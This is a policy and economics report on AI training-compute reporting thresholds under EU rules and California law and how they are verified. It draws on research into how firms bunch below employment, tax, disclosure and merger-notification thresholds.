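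The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP, and the margin allowed for estimates does not raise it to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider whose logs record 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has crossed the threshold, even though an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 would have been within the margin. The guidelines do not specify what a provider should do when two acceptable methods produce estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

Providers must make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, when they know least. They must notify the Commission if the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. If every total within the margin of error were equally likely, a provider with an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 would have a 31% chance of crossing. The Commission gives no percentage for "reasonably likely", but it expects a provider that starts below the threshold to monitor its compute closely. If the model crosses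 the threshold, the provider's duties begin at that moment, even if the Commission finds out later.

A provider that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. It would therefore report a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP as 1.0 × 10^25, although the total is above the 10^25 threshold.

SB 53 sets no error margin. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and its own framework, but not a failure to publish a report because of a mistaken compute total. A developer with an estimate of 0.95 × 10^26 would be wise to record how it reached that figure.

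### Who can check the figure

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking declared figures and finding undeclared runs. One method they discuss for checking declared figures is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates. The company in the example used 7.2 million chip-hours. If it claimed to have trained on only 8 trillion tokens, that would imply a utilisation of about 19%, and an inspector could reasonably ask what else the chips were doing. There might be an innocent explanation, such as experiments or a long breakdown.

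The developer's records are the best evidence. Training logs can show the chips, hours, tokens and measured utilisation, and saved checkpoints can show which run started from which model. These records won't reveal a run that the developer left out.

Cloud providers' bills are independent of the developer's logs. They show chip-hours rather than FLOP, but chip-hours set an upper limit on the compute used. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours. A customer that rented fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips at that precision. A larger bill does not prove that the customer crossed it, since the customer may have been training several models or answering users' questions. A developer can also rent from several companies, in which case no single bill shows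 the total.

Erben and colleagues consider monitoring large computing clusters to detect undeclared training runs. Training spread across many small sites would be harder to detect this way, although spreading it out would not change the amount of compute that legally counts.

The European Commission can demand information from a provider even if its model is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Technical documentation for general-purpose models must already include the compute used in training, but providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement.

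An official who reads a compute figure also needs to know which definition the provider used, because the same model can have two correct totals. The European Commission uses cumulative compute when assessing systemic risk, but for other general-purpose models it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

The Commission can also evaluate a model directly. An evaluation measures capabilities, and officials with access to the parameters can count them, but the parameters do not record how many tokens the model processed in training. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so officials will probably have to choose which compute totals to question.

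California's SB 53 does not require developers to file or publish a compute figure, and it gives state officials no specific power to demand one. The attorney general could seek compute records in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

A whistleblower could supply that reason. An employee may know about a training run that the company left out of every document it sent to the state, or about a discussion of how to count it. However, SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineers who run the chips may not qualify. Those who don't would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A single engineer may also know only part of the total compute.

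California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations will report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance. SB 813 does not require them to report an individual developer's compute, nor does it require any developer to hire them.

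The other law, AB 1405, regulates audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A system for counting compute could be one of these controls. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may perform these audits, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must describe any material gaps in their evidence or access and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor who saw the chip-hours but not the token counts would have to disclose that gap if it was material.

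The auditor gives this report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to send it to the state. AB 1405 also does not require companies to have an audit. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers. A company that estimates it trained its largest model with 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP will regard itself as exempt, so it has no legal reason to hire an auditor who might find the missing 10%.

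## How firms respond to employment-size thresholds

Economists know much more about how firms respond to employment thresholds than about how AI developers respond to compute thresholds, because many countries exempt small employers from some duties and keep records of every firm's size. The best-studied threshold is France's, at 50 employees. During the 1990s and 2000s, a firm that reached it had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and a works council, an elected staff body that the firm had to consult and fund. It also had to send the labour ministry details of its employment contracts every month, and dismissing ten or more people at once became harder and more expensive.

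### The pile-up at 49

French tax records show a large excess of firms just below 50 employees. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) reports 9,916 firms with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51 in the pooled records for 1994 to 2000. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have the same number a year later (34%) than firms with 40 (17%) or 59 (11%).

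Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the rules cost. They had tax records for about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. In most countries firm sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to

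n^(−β)

The number of firms at each employment size roughly follows a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. In France the exponent, β, is about 1.8, but the line breaks at 50 employees, with more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer from 50 to about 58. After that the line resumes with the same slope but at a lower level.

Garicano and colleagues attribute the lower level to a continuing cost for each worker. If labour costs more above the threshold, every firm there hires fewer people than it otherwise would, which leaves fewer firms at any given size. In their model,

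T = τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ))

where T is the number of firms relative to the line below the threshold, τ is the cost of labour relative to that of an exempt firm, and θ measures how output grows with the workforce. At θ = 0.8, a firm that hires 10% more workers produces about 8% more. The exponent is then −4, and a 2.3% increase in labour costs, their central estimate, gives 1.023^(−4) ≈ 0.91, or 9% fewer firms at each size. If θ is 0.5, the same 9% gap implies a cost of 5.9%. The firm-size data cannot settle which value is right, so they took 0.8 from earlier research.

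According to these estimates, crossing the threshold costs little for firms just above it. The total cost is about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700, for a firm with 50 employees, and more than ten workers' annual wages for a firm with 500. Most of the burden therefore falls on firms far too large to avoid the threshold by staying at 49 employees.

### From a pile-up to a cost for the economy

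The cost to the whole economy depends on whether wages can fall. If they can, workers absorb much of the extra labour cost through lower pay, and Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of this is the time and money firms spend on compliance. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP.

France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, however, so employers may cut jobs instead of pay. Garicano and colleagues assume that wages adjust 70% as much as they would in a fully flexible market, a figure they chose to match the difference in long-run unemployment between France and the United States. The loss then rises to 3.4% of GDP, with about 140,000 fewer jobs. In an early draft, they estimated a wider range, from under 1% with flexible wages to over 5% with rigid ones.

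Gourio and Roys reach a far smaller figure from the same kind of records. They treat most of the cost as a one-off expense, such as the time a manager spends learning the rules, and estimate it at about one year of an average employee's salary. The continuing cost is equivalent to a payroll tax of 0.04%. In their model, abolishing the rules raises output by 0.27%, or by 0.02% to 0.03% if the number of firms can change.

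Their evidence for a one-off cost comes from firms that had already been larger. Among all firms, 2.4 times as many had 49 employees as had 50, but among firms that had once had more than 55, the ratio was only 1.47. A firm that has already paid to set up a works council has less reason to avoid the threshold when it shrinks and grows again, which also helps explain why some firms have exactly 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues reply that the cost can't be purely one-off, because firms that were recently above the threshold still tend to stay at 49. Both findings fit a mixture of one-off and continuing costs.

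The highest of these estimates is more than a hundred times the lowest, although both teams started from almost the same amount of bunching. Bunching shows that firms respond to a threshold, but estimating the threshold's cost from it requires assumptions about wages, how long the cost lasts and how firms would grow without the threshold.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines whether size thresholds also discourage innovation. A firm that expects more regulation at 50 employees has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold. Firms usually innovate more when their export markets expand for reasons outside their control, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce total innovation by 5.7%,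 enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

Only patents for small improvements declined. A firm with a major invention can expect to grow far past 50 employees, so the cost of crossing that threshold matters little to it.

### How much of the pile-up is real

All these studies relied mainly on the employee numbers that firms declared on their tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checked these numbers against payroll records, which employers file for each worker so that the state can calculate pensions and other benefits. These records are harder to falsify, because leaving out a worker affects that person's benefits and can bring heavy fines.

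On the tax form, firms report their average number of employees at the end of each quarter. Askenazy and colleagues calculated the same average from the payroll records for 2002 to 2015, using the start and end dates of every job, and the peak at 49 disappeared. They also found no visible break at 50 when they counted full-time equivalents.

Even at sizes where firms had nothing to gain by underreporting, only 10% to 20% declared a number that matched the payroll count exactly, and about half declared too few employees. A firm that declares 37 employees when it has 38 has probably just counted carelessly. But close to 50 employees, the share that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70%. Careless counting alone would not cause such a jump at the one size where a lower number was useful.

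The share of firms that left exactly one employee out of their declared total jumped among those with 50 employees, the share that left out exactly two jumped among those with 51, and so on, with each omission bringing the total to 49. The pattern weakened as the number of missing employees grew, but Askenazy and colleagues could still detect it in firms with more than 70 employees.

Random error in the payroll data doesn't explain the apparent under-reporting. If many firms really had 49 employees and the payroll count was sometimes wrong by one, some would appear to have 50 and to be under-reporting, but about as many would appear to have 48 and to be over-reporting. Askenazy and colleagues found the jump at 50 and no matching jump at 48.

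Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much. They noted that workers are hard to hide, that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and that firms near the threshold also seemed to lengthen working hours and invest more per worker, as they would if they were actually avoiding new hires. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data. Their charts for 2000 still show a break with the payroll headcount on December 31, although it is less clear than in the tax data.

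Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declared every worker to the payroll system but wrote a lower total on a different form, so the point about hidden workers doesn't address their finding. Some of the other evidence for a real response is also weaker than it looks. Gourio and Roys found unusually high output per worker at 49 employees, but a firm with 52 employees that declares 49 will appear 6% more productive than it is. Aghion and colleagues' group of firms just below 50 employees probably includes some that were really above 50.

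The threshold also seems to have had little effect on actual growth. Firms that declared 49 employees were much more likely than others to declare 49 again the next year, but in the payroll records they grew about as fast as firms that declared 50 or more. Askenazy and colleagues found slightly less year-to-year variation in true size just below the threshold, which may reflect a small effect on actual employment. On this evidence, most of the French pile-up comes from how firms report their size.

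### Why a number on a tax form mattered

Works council and profit-sharing duties depended on a firm's legal workforce, measured in full-time equivalents, not on the headcount in its tax form. A firm with 40 full-time and 20 half-time employees had a headcount of 60 but a legal workforce of 50. The legal count also included many agency workers, whom the tax form left out. Before 2019, a firm generally had to set up a works council once its legal workforce had reached 50 in any 12 months of the previous three years, and it then had a year to comply.

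Firms complied according to the headcount they had declared. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the number of full-time equivalents reached 50. Fewer than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed an election report, although the law clearly applied to them. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern.

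Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to differences in who had access to each number. Company registries published the headcount from firms' accounts, and free websites showed each firm's size band. Unions and employees could not calculate the legal workforce because they had no access to everyone's contracts and hours. The only outsider entitled to the full information was an auditor appointed by the works council, so workers at a firm without a council could not prove that the firm was required to have one. Tax officials ignored the headcount because it did not usually affect the tax bill, and labour inspectors concentrated on workers whom employers had not declared.

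A dispute over profit-sharing in 2005 shows how hard the legal count was to enforce. The works council's auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, 50.00 in January 2005 and 50.14 in March. The employer's auditor calculated 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33 for the same months, a difference of less than one full-time employee each time. Workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the higher figures in June 2017.

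### Weaker effects in Italy and India

Most countries' thresholds have a much less visible effect on firm sizes than France's. In Italy, firms with more than 15 workers have long faced stricter rules on dismissal. Garicano and colleagues cite Schivardi and Torrini (2008), among others, who found that Italian firms grew more slowly just below the threshold but that the overall distribution of firm sizes changed little. *Firm size distribution in Italy and employment protection* (2014) does report a break at 15 workers, with different power laws fitting the firms below and above it. The two findings are compatible because slightly slower growth near a threshold can bend the distribution without producing a spike like the one in France.

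Aghion and colleagues cite Amirapu and Gechter's 2020 study of India, which has an important threshold at 10 workers, as an example of how breaks at regulatory thresholds are often hard to see. They suggest that the French break is clearer because France has many inspectors and strong unions. A firm that never expects an inspection has little reason to stay small. The payroll evidence means this explanation needs adjusting, because French enforcement depended heavily on the headcount that firms declared. Strong unions gave firms a reason to care about their declared headcount, and firms could choose what to declare because it wasn't checked.

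A smooth distribution around a threshold can therefore mean that complying with the rule costs firms little, that nobody enforces it, or that firms can't control their size precisely. It could also mean that the researcher is using a measure of size that firms don't adjust, as with the French payroll records. Garicano and colleagues mention inconsistent enforcement, measurement error, and many overlapping thresholds as possible reasons for the weak effects found outside France.

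### The 2019 PACTE reform

The French government responded to complaints about thresholds with the PACTE law of May 22, 2019. Certain duties, including profit-sharing, now apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. A firm that hires extra staff for one large order no longer risks acquiring these duties permanently.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, expected the reform to remove part of the motive for under-reporting, since some managers only want to avoid the cost of a new scheme when their growth may not last. The reform does less to change the motive of managers who object to sharing profits at all. It could even make a brief dip in headcount more valuable, because a firm's duties now begin only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold. A firm with 55 employees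 for four years and 49 in the fifth has to start counting again, whereas its duties would have begun long before under the older rules.

Askenazy and colleagues also doubt the case for the reform. Its supporters cited the high cost estimates, which assume that firms above the 50-employee threshold obey the rules, but many did not. Askenazy and colleagues would rather have the state check firm size against the payroll records it already holds. Their data stop in 2016, before the reform, so they can't show whether it worked.

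### What carries over to compute thresholds

The French findings on reporting apply most directly to AI. A French firm could safely declare 49 employees because the people who wanted to enforce the rules saw only the declared number, and the officials who held better records used them for other purposes. American state regulators are in an even weaker position, because developers don't have to file a compute total and private companies hold the closest equivalent of payroll records.

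Compute also leaves more room for disagreement than headcount does. In the profit-sharing case, the auditors' headcounts differed by less than 2%, and the courts took eight years to choose between them. The European Commission allows a 30% margin for compute estimates.

The careless errors in French tax returns show the risk of inferring intent from a single figure. Half of all firms declared too few employees even when they gained nothing by it. Askenazy and colleagues could identify deliberate under-reporting only because they had data on thousands of firms and a second, independent count for each. Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because only a few dozen models are near the thresholds and most of them have no second count.

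Some companies might split into smaller firms to stay below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues found little sign of this in France. The break at 50 employees appeared among independent firms as well as subsidiaries, and there was no surge of new firms with 45 to 49 employees. But the break became less pronounced when they added up the subsidiaries in each business group, so a few groups may have divided their staff. A French group that does this must keep separate accounts and show that each part runs itself. Dividing a training project between affiliates may be easier, so the French result is only mildly reassuring about California's failure to combine affiliates' compute.

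Estimates of what the French rules cost firms are much harder to apply to AI, because the duties go far beyond paperwork. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 50 or more employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 per firm. They attribute around €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, which seems too high. They price the works council's budget at €29,000, but 0.2% of the payroll of 50 people earning €30,000 each is only €3,000. With that correction, the two duties account for about €30,000, of which €20,000 is profit shared with staff. A compute threshold does not make a developer share its profits or consult its employees. The closest parallel is probably between some managers' reluctance to involve others in their decisions and a developer's reluctance to publish its safety practices.

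Even so, the French estimates suggest that a small cost can keep firms much smaller than they would otherwise be. In Garicano and colleagues' model, crossing the threshold costs a firm with 59 employees about €14,000 a year, or 0.9% of the payroll of a firm with 49. Firms that would otherwise have grown to as many as 59 employees, about 20% more, therefore stay at 49. In the earlier calculation for AI, a compliance cost of 1% of the compute bill similarly affected plans up to 14% above the threshold. But the French figure comes from declared headcounts, so it probably exaggerates how many firms actually stayed smaller.

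The other major difference is speed. A French firm may spend years close to 50 employees, hiring one person at a time. It has many chances to stop at 49, and its employees can see roughly how many colleagues they have. A developer's training runs are separate events that few outsiders can observe. A five-year waiting period like the one in the PACTE law would also have a very different effect on AI, because a firm of 50 people is usually still small five years later, but if a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, it will increase by a factor of more than 3,000 in that time.

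## How firms respond to tax and disclosure thresholds

A French firm that reached 50 employees took on a works council, profit-sharing and several other duties at once, so it is hard to tell which of these duties firms were trying to avoid by staying below 50. Crossing some tax and disclosure thresholds changes much less. The closest match to a compute threshold is a Spanish one at €6 million of annual revenue. Tax inspectors watch firms above it more closely, but the taxes and rates are the same on both sides.

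### Closer scrutiny in Spain

Spain set up its Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995. Firms on both sides of the €6 million threshold file the same forms, and the same computer system compares their returns with those of their trading partners. But the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average, so they are more likely to follow up a discrepancy.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that many firms reported revenue just below the threshold. To measure this, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of revenues, leaving out the range around €6 million, and compared it with the actual number of firms in that range. The size of the response is then

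average response ≈ excess firms below the threshold ÷ firms per euro of revenue on the smooth curve

If the curve predicts 100 firms in each €10,000 band and there are 940 more than predicted below the threshold, the average response is 9.4 bands, or €94,000. This matches the estimate in their 2015 working paper, which covers 1995 to 2007, and equals about 1.6% of revenue. The average includes firms that did not respond; those that responded cut their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

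Records of what the firms bought help show whether they really sold less. A firm that would have more than €6 million in revenue without the threshold is probably a little more productive than firms that would be just below it anyway. If it cut its output to stay under the threshold, it would need less material and labour per euro of revenue than they do. Both ratios would then be low just below the threshold and rise sharply just above it.

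Hiding sales, by contrast, raises a firm's spending on inputs as a share of reported revenue. Suppose a firm with €6.4 million in revenue spends €5 million on materials and €0.7 million on wages, or 78% and 11% of revenue. If it reports only €5.95 million, the ratios become 84% and 12%. Both ratios would therefore be high among firms just below the threshold and lower among firms above it.

In the data, materials fell from almost 80% of revenue just below the threshold to 78% above it, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. Lower output can't explain the fall in materials, and hidden sales alone can't explain the rise in wages. The pattern fits firms that hide some sales, overstate their purchases and pay part of their wages off the books, all of which save tax. Because firms choose which side of the threshold to be on, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez use the test only to rule out explanations, and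 it rules out the possibility that firms respond purely by producing less.

Taxable profit also jumps at the threshold, from 5% of revenue to 6%, and the difference persists among firms far from it. For a firm with €6 million in revenue, the extra percentage point means €60,000 more taxable profit and €19,500 more corporate tax a year. If declared wages also rise by one percentage point of revenue, the firm owes about €22,800 more in payroll tax. Crossing the threshold is expensive mainly because firms then pay more of the tax they already owed, so a firm that already paid all the tax it owed would have little reason to avoid crossing.

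The firms did not respond the same way to a lower tax rate. Spain taxed small firms at a corporate rate five percentage points below the normal one, and the revenue limit for this lower rate rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching below any of these limits, even among profitable firms.

Firms responded most strongly to scrutiny in industries where scrutiny would have been most effective. The average response was €110,000 to €150,000 in transport, specialised construction and metal manufacturing, where firms sell less than 10% of their output to consumers, and €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. A sale to another business appears in both companies' records, so an auditor can compare them. A restaurant's cash sales leave much less evidence, so an extra auditor makes less difference.

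### Thresholds for value-added tax

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses charge their customers, and they can reclaim the VAT on their own purchases. Most countries exempt small sellers. In Britain, a business must register for VAT once its taxable sales exceed £90,000 in any 12-month period (Caffrey 2026, *VAT Threshold*). A hairdresser who reaches £90,000 and can't raise prices owes a sixth of that, or £15,000 a year, minus the VAT on supplies.

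In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues examined the tax records of almost a million British companies from 2004 to 2015, when the VAT registration threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000. The excess number of companies just below the threshold was about 1.36 times the number normally found in a £1,000 band of turnover. By the Spanish measure, this implies an average response of about £1,400, or roughly 2% of turnover.

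The average is small partly because 43% of companies below the threshold had registered anyway. A company that sells mainly to other businesses loses little by charging VAT, since its customers can reclaim it, and registration lets the company reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, the excess was about 0.5 bands in the industries that sold least to consumers and about 1.4 in those that sold most. A threshold can therefore have a small average effect but a strong effect on one group. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the response came from companies selling less and how much from companies hiding sales, though they found some signs of under-reporting.

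Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, found that a company's growth starts to slow when its turnover comes within about £22,000 of the threshold. The slowdown eventually reaches two to three percentage points, compared with an average growth rate of 7%. Cost growth slows too, which suggests that the companies are doing less business rather than only reporting less. A trader who hides cash sales could also leave out the matching purchases, but would lose the tax deduction for them.

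Liu, Lockwood and Tam also cite an official survey in which 20% of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted to doing something to stay below it. Of those, 47% had closed for a time or stopped advertising, 21% had turned down work and 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves. Having customers buy the materials reduces the trader's turnover without changing the work. A builder who does a £10,000 job with £4,000 of materials records £6,000 if the customer buys them. The survey relies on businesses admitting what they did, so it probably understates the use of illegal methods.

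The British government froze the VAT registration threshold at £85,000 in 2017, and inflation then pushed more businesses towards it. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, estimated that more than 26,000 businesses were bunching below the threshold in 2018–19, slightly more of them sole traders than companies. In *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's official forecaster, forecast that the number would rise from 23,000 in 2017–18 to 44,000 by 2025–26, and that the lost turnover would grow from £110 million to £350 million. The government raised the threshold to £90,000 in 2024, so the forecast was never fully tested.

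Finland provides better evidence on paperwork alone. When a Finnish business passed €8,500 in annual sales, it had to pay VAT, learn the rules and file regular reports. *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2019) separated the effect of the tax from that of the paperwork by studying reforms that changed one at a time. Large changes in the tax did not affect the bunching, according to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, in which the government's economic research institute, VATT, summarized an earlier version of the paper. A relief scheme introduced in 2004 did not affect it either. But in 2010 small firms gained the right to report annually instead of monthly, the relief became easier to claim, and bunching clearly fell.

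The researchers estimated that compliance costs about €1,600, and found no sign that evasion or company splitting caused the bunching. The businesses seem to have sold less instead. This is the strongest evidence that a reporting burden can keep firms small without a tax increase. However, €1,600 is 19% of the €8,500 threshold, while a $1 million compliance cost is 1% of a $100 million training run. Many of these entrepreneurs could also stay below the threshold by taking a few weeks off.

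### Splitting one company into several

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing its business among several legal entities. Japan gave large companies a reason to do this when it introduced VAT in 1989. Companies with sales of up to ¥500 million could use a simplified method, which calculated their tax as if their value added (roughly sales minus purchases) were 20% of sales, or 10% for wholesalers. Companies whose actual value added was higher than that paid less tax under this method.

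Suppose a company has sales of ¥900 million and value added equal to 40% of sales. At the original tax rate of 3%, it owes ¥10.8 million. If it splits into two companies with sales of ¥450 million each, keeping the same customers, staff and total output, each can be taxed under the simplified method as if its value added were 20% of sales. Together they then owe ¥5.4 million.

*The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (Onji, 2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began. A cluster of corporations appeared just below ¥500 million after 1989, and Onji concluded that large firms were incorporating parts of their business separately. Comparing the two periods rules out a cluster that already existed for another reason, such as a preference for round numbers.

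Splitting is less common elsewhere. The Spanish tax agency has documented cases, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest that splitting is one reason the bunching in Spain is spread over a range of revenues instead of forming a single spike. In the British survey, 10% of the businesses that had held down their turnover said they had split, which is only about 2% of all unregistered businesses near the threshold. The French employment records showed little sign of splitting.

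These differences probably reflect how much a company gains from splitting up and how separate the parts must be. The Japanese company in the example halves its tax bill, and its two parts can keep working together, just as affiliates that train parts of the same AI model could.

### Why many taxpayers don't move

Many Pakistani taxpayers stayed just above a tax notch, although a slightly lower income would have left them with more money after tax. Kleven and Waseem found that, among taxpayers who should have left these income ranges, frictions prevented about 90% of wage earners and between 50% and 80% of the self-employed from doing so.

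They used this share to estimate how people would respond without frictions. If a is the share who stay put, then

response without frictions = observed response ÷ (1 − a)

If frictions keep 90% of firms from responding to a threshold, the response without frictions is ten times the observed one. The Spanish study uses the same method. It estimates an average response of €94,000 across all firms. Its lower estimate for the firms that responded is €276,000, nearly three times as large, because about two-thirds of the firms that should have left the range just above €6 million stayed there.

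Ignorance, inattention and fixed contracts all keep taxpayers from adjusting their income. Wage earners can rarely arrange a slightly lower salary, which helps explain why the self-employed adjusted more. A company training a model near 10^26 FLOP has lawyers and plans its compute months in advance, so ignorance should matter much less. It is more likely to be constrained by chip contracts, release dates and promises to investors. AI developers might therefore bunch below a reporting threshold even if few taxpayers bunch at tax thresholds.

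Bunching can also understate a threshold's effect because it measures only what happens nearby. A firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base, and the loss can accumulate. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, begin with a simple model in which each firm is either small or large. Every year, a share q of small firms become large and a share h of large firms become small. In the long run,

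share of large firms = q ÷ (q + h)

If small firms become large at rate q and large firms stop being large at rate h, a threshold that deters a fraction p of the firms that would have grown lowers q to (1 − p)q. When q and h are both 5%, half of all firms are large. If the threshold deters 30% of the firms about to cross it, that share falls to 3.5 ÷ 8.5, or 41%. This means almost 18% fewer large firms, including fewer firms far above the threshold.

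Jysmä and colleagues tested a fuller version of this model on a Finnish payroll tax. Until the end of 2009, firms that claimed more than €50,500 a year in depreciation, the annual loss in value of their equipment and buildings, paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. They estimate that the higher rate reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms claiming more than eight times the threshold amount. It also lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10% in the firms it affected. A standard before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the threshold found almost no effect, because some of the firms below it were there only to avoid the higher rate.

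The long-run effect is probably weaker for compute thresholds, because it depends on large firms becoming small again, and AI developers seldom go back to much smaller training runs. If h is zero in the simple model, every firm eventually becomes large whatever the value of p, and the threshold only delays this.

### Thresholds that trigger disclosure

Private companies in Europe must disclose more as they grow. Under EU accounting law, a company generally loses the exemptions for small companies when it exceeds two of the three limits on total assets, turnover and number of employees. It may then have to publish its income statement and pay for an audit. *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) found that firms hold down their size to stay under these limits. The "proprietary costs" in the title are the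 losses a firm suffers when competitors, customers or suppliers learn its margins.

A firm can exceed one of the three limits and keep its exemptions, so a study of any single measure will miss some of the avoidance. The Spanish data, for example, contain a second, smaller cluster of firms at about €4.75 million of revenue, where an external audit becomes compulsory, but Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez find it hard to interpret because the audit rule also depends on other measures.

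The European firms may have had a stronger motive for secrecy than AI developers do. A published income statement reveals a company's profits to its competitors, who would probably have less immediate use for an AI developer's safety framework.

Many American stock market rules apply only to companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, exceeds a set amount. At $75 million, for instance, a company has generally had to file its reports sooner and, for much of the period since 2004, to pay an auditor to examine its internal controls. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies bunched just below several such thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the amount of bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

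The estimate measures what companies seem willing to give up, so it can include lost secrecy and managers' time as well as accountants' fees. It also depends on a model, as the widely differing French estimates did. But 4% of a company's value is far more than a few hundred hours of paperwork would cost. Ewens and colleagues conclude that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies.

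A company only partly controls its public float. It can buy back shares or delay issuing new ones, but it can't set the share price. The rules also measure the float on a single day each year, so a company can benefit from timing these moves around that day. Cumulative compute isn't measured on a set date, and the developer controls almost everything that counts toward it.

### Mergers exempt from notification

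American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them, so that officials can investigate and try to block any that would harm competition. In 2001, Congress raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million. A smaller merger that harms competition is still illegal, but officials now have to find out about it themselves.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with those that still required notification. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, while exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of this rise to the loss of scrutiny. The prohibition on harmful mergers had not changed, so notification itself must have been deterring some of them. Companies with exempt deals avoided some paperwork, but mainly they avoided the risk of losing the deal.

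Some companies also structure acquisitions to stay below the deal value that triggers antitrust review. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below that threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more freedom to set a low price. A buyer can, for example, pay a founder less for the company and more for staying on as a manager. The parties negotiate the deal's value themselves, and both gain if it escapes review.

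### Where responses are largest

The table compares these thresholds with the employment thresholds in France, Italy and India. In another French study, *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, Moreau (2019) used bunching to estimate how easily firms replace workers with machines, and had to allow for firms that under-reported their size.

| Threshold and study | What crossing brings | Size of response | Real or reporting response |
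|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, €6 million revenue (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez) | Closer tax scrutiny at the same rates | 1.6% lower revenue on average; 4.6% to 8.7% among firms that respond | Largely reporting |
| UK, VAT registration (Liu and colleagues) | VAT on sales and regular returns | About 2% lower turnover on average; growth 2 to 3 points slower | Both; the slower growth looks real |
| Finland, VAT at €8,500 (Harju and colleagues) | VAT, plus about €1,600 in compliance costs | Heavy bunching, which fell when reporting became easier | Real |
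| Finland, payroll tax at €50,500 depreciation (Jysmä and colleagues) | Payroll tax rate 2.5 points higher | 18% fewer firms above the threshold | Mostly real |
| Japan, VAT at ¥500 million (Onji) | Loss of a simplified tax method | New cluster below the threshold after 1989 | Reporting, through company splitting |
| Pakistan, income tax (Kleven and Waseem) | Higher tax rate on all income | Sharp bunching, although most people just above don't move | About two-thirds real among wage earners |
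| EU, private company accounts (Bernard and colleagues) | Published income statement, audit | More firms than expected below the limits | Unclear |
| US, public float (Ewens and colleagues) | Disclosure and governance rules | Bunching that implies a cost of about 4% of market value | Unclear |
| US, merger notification (Wollmann) | Review before the merger | Sharp rise in exempt mergers between competitors | Real |
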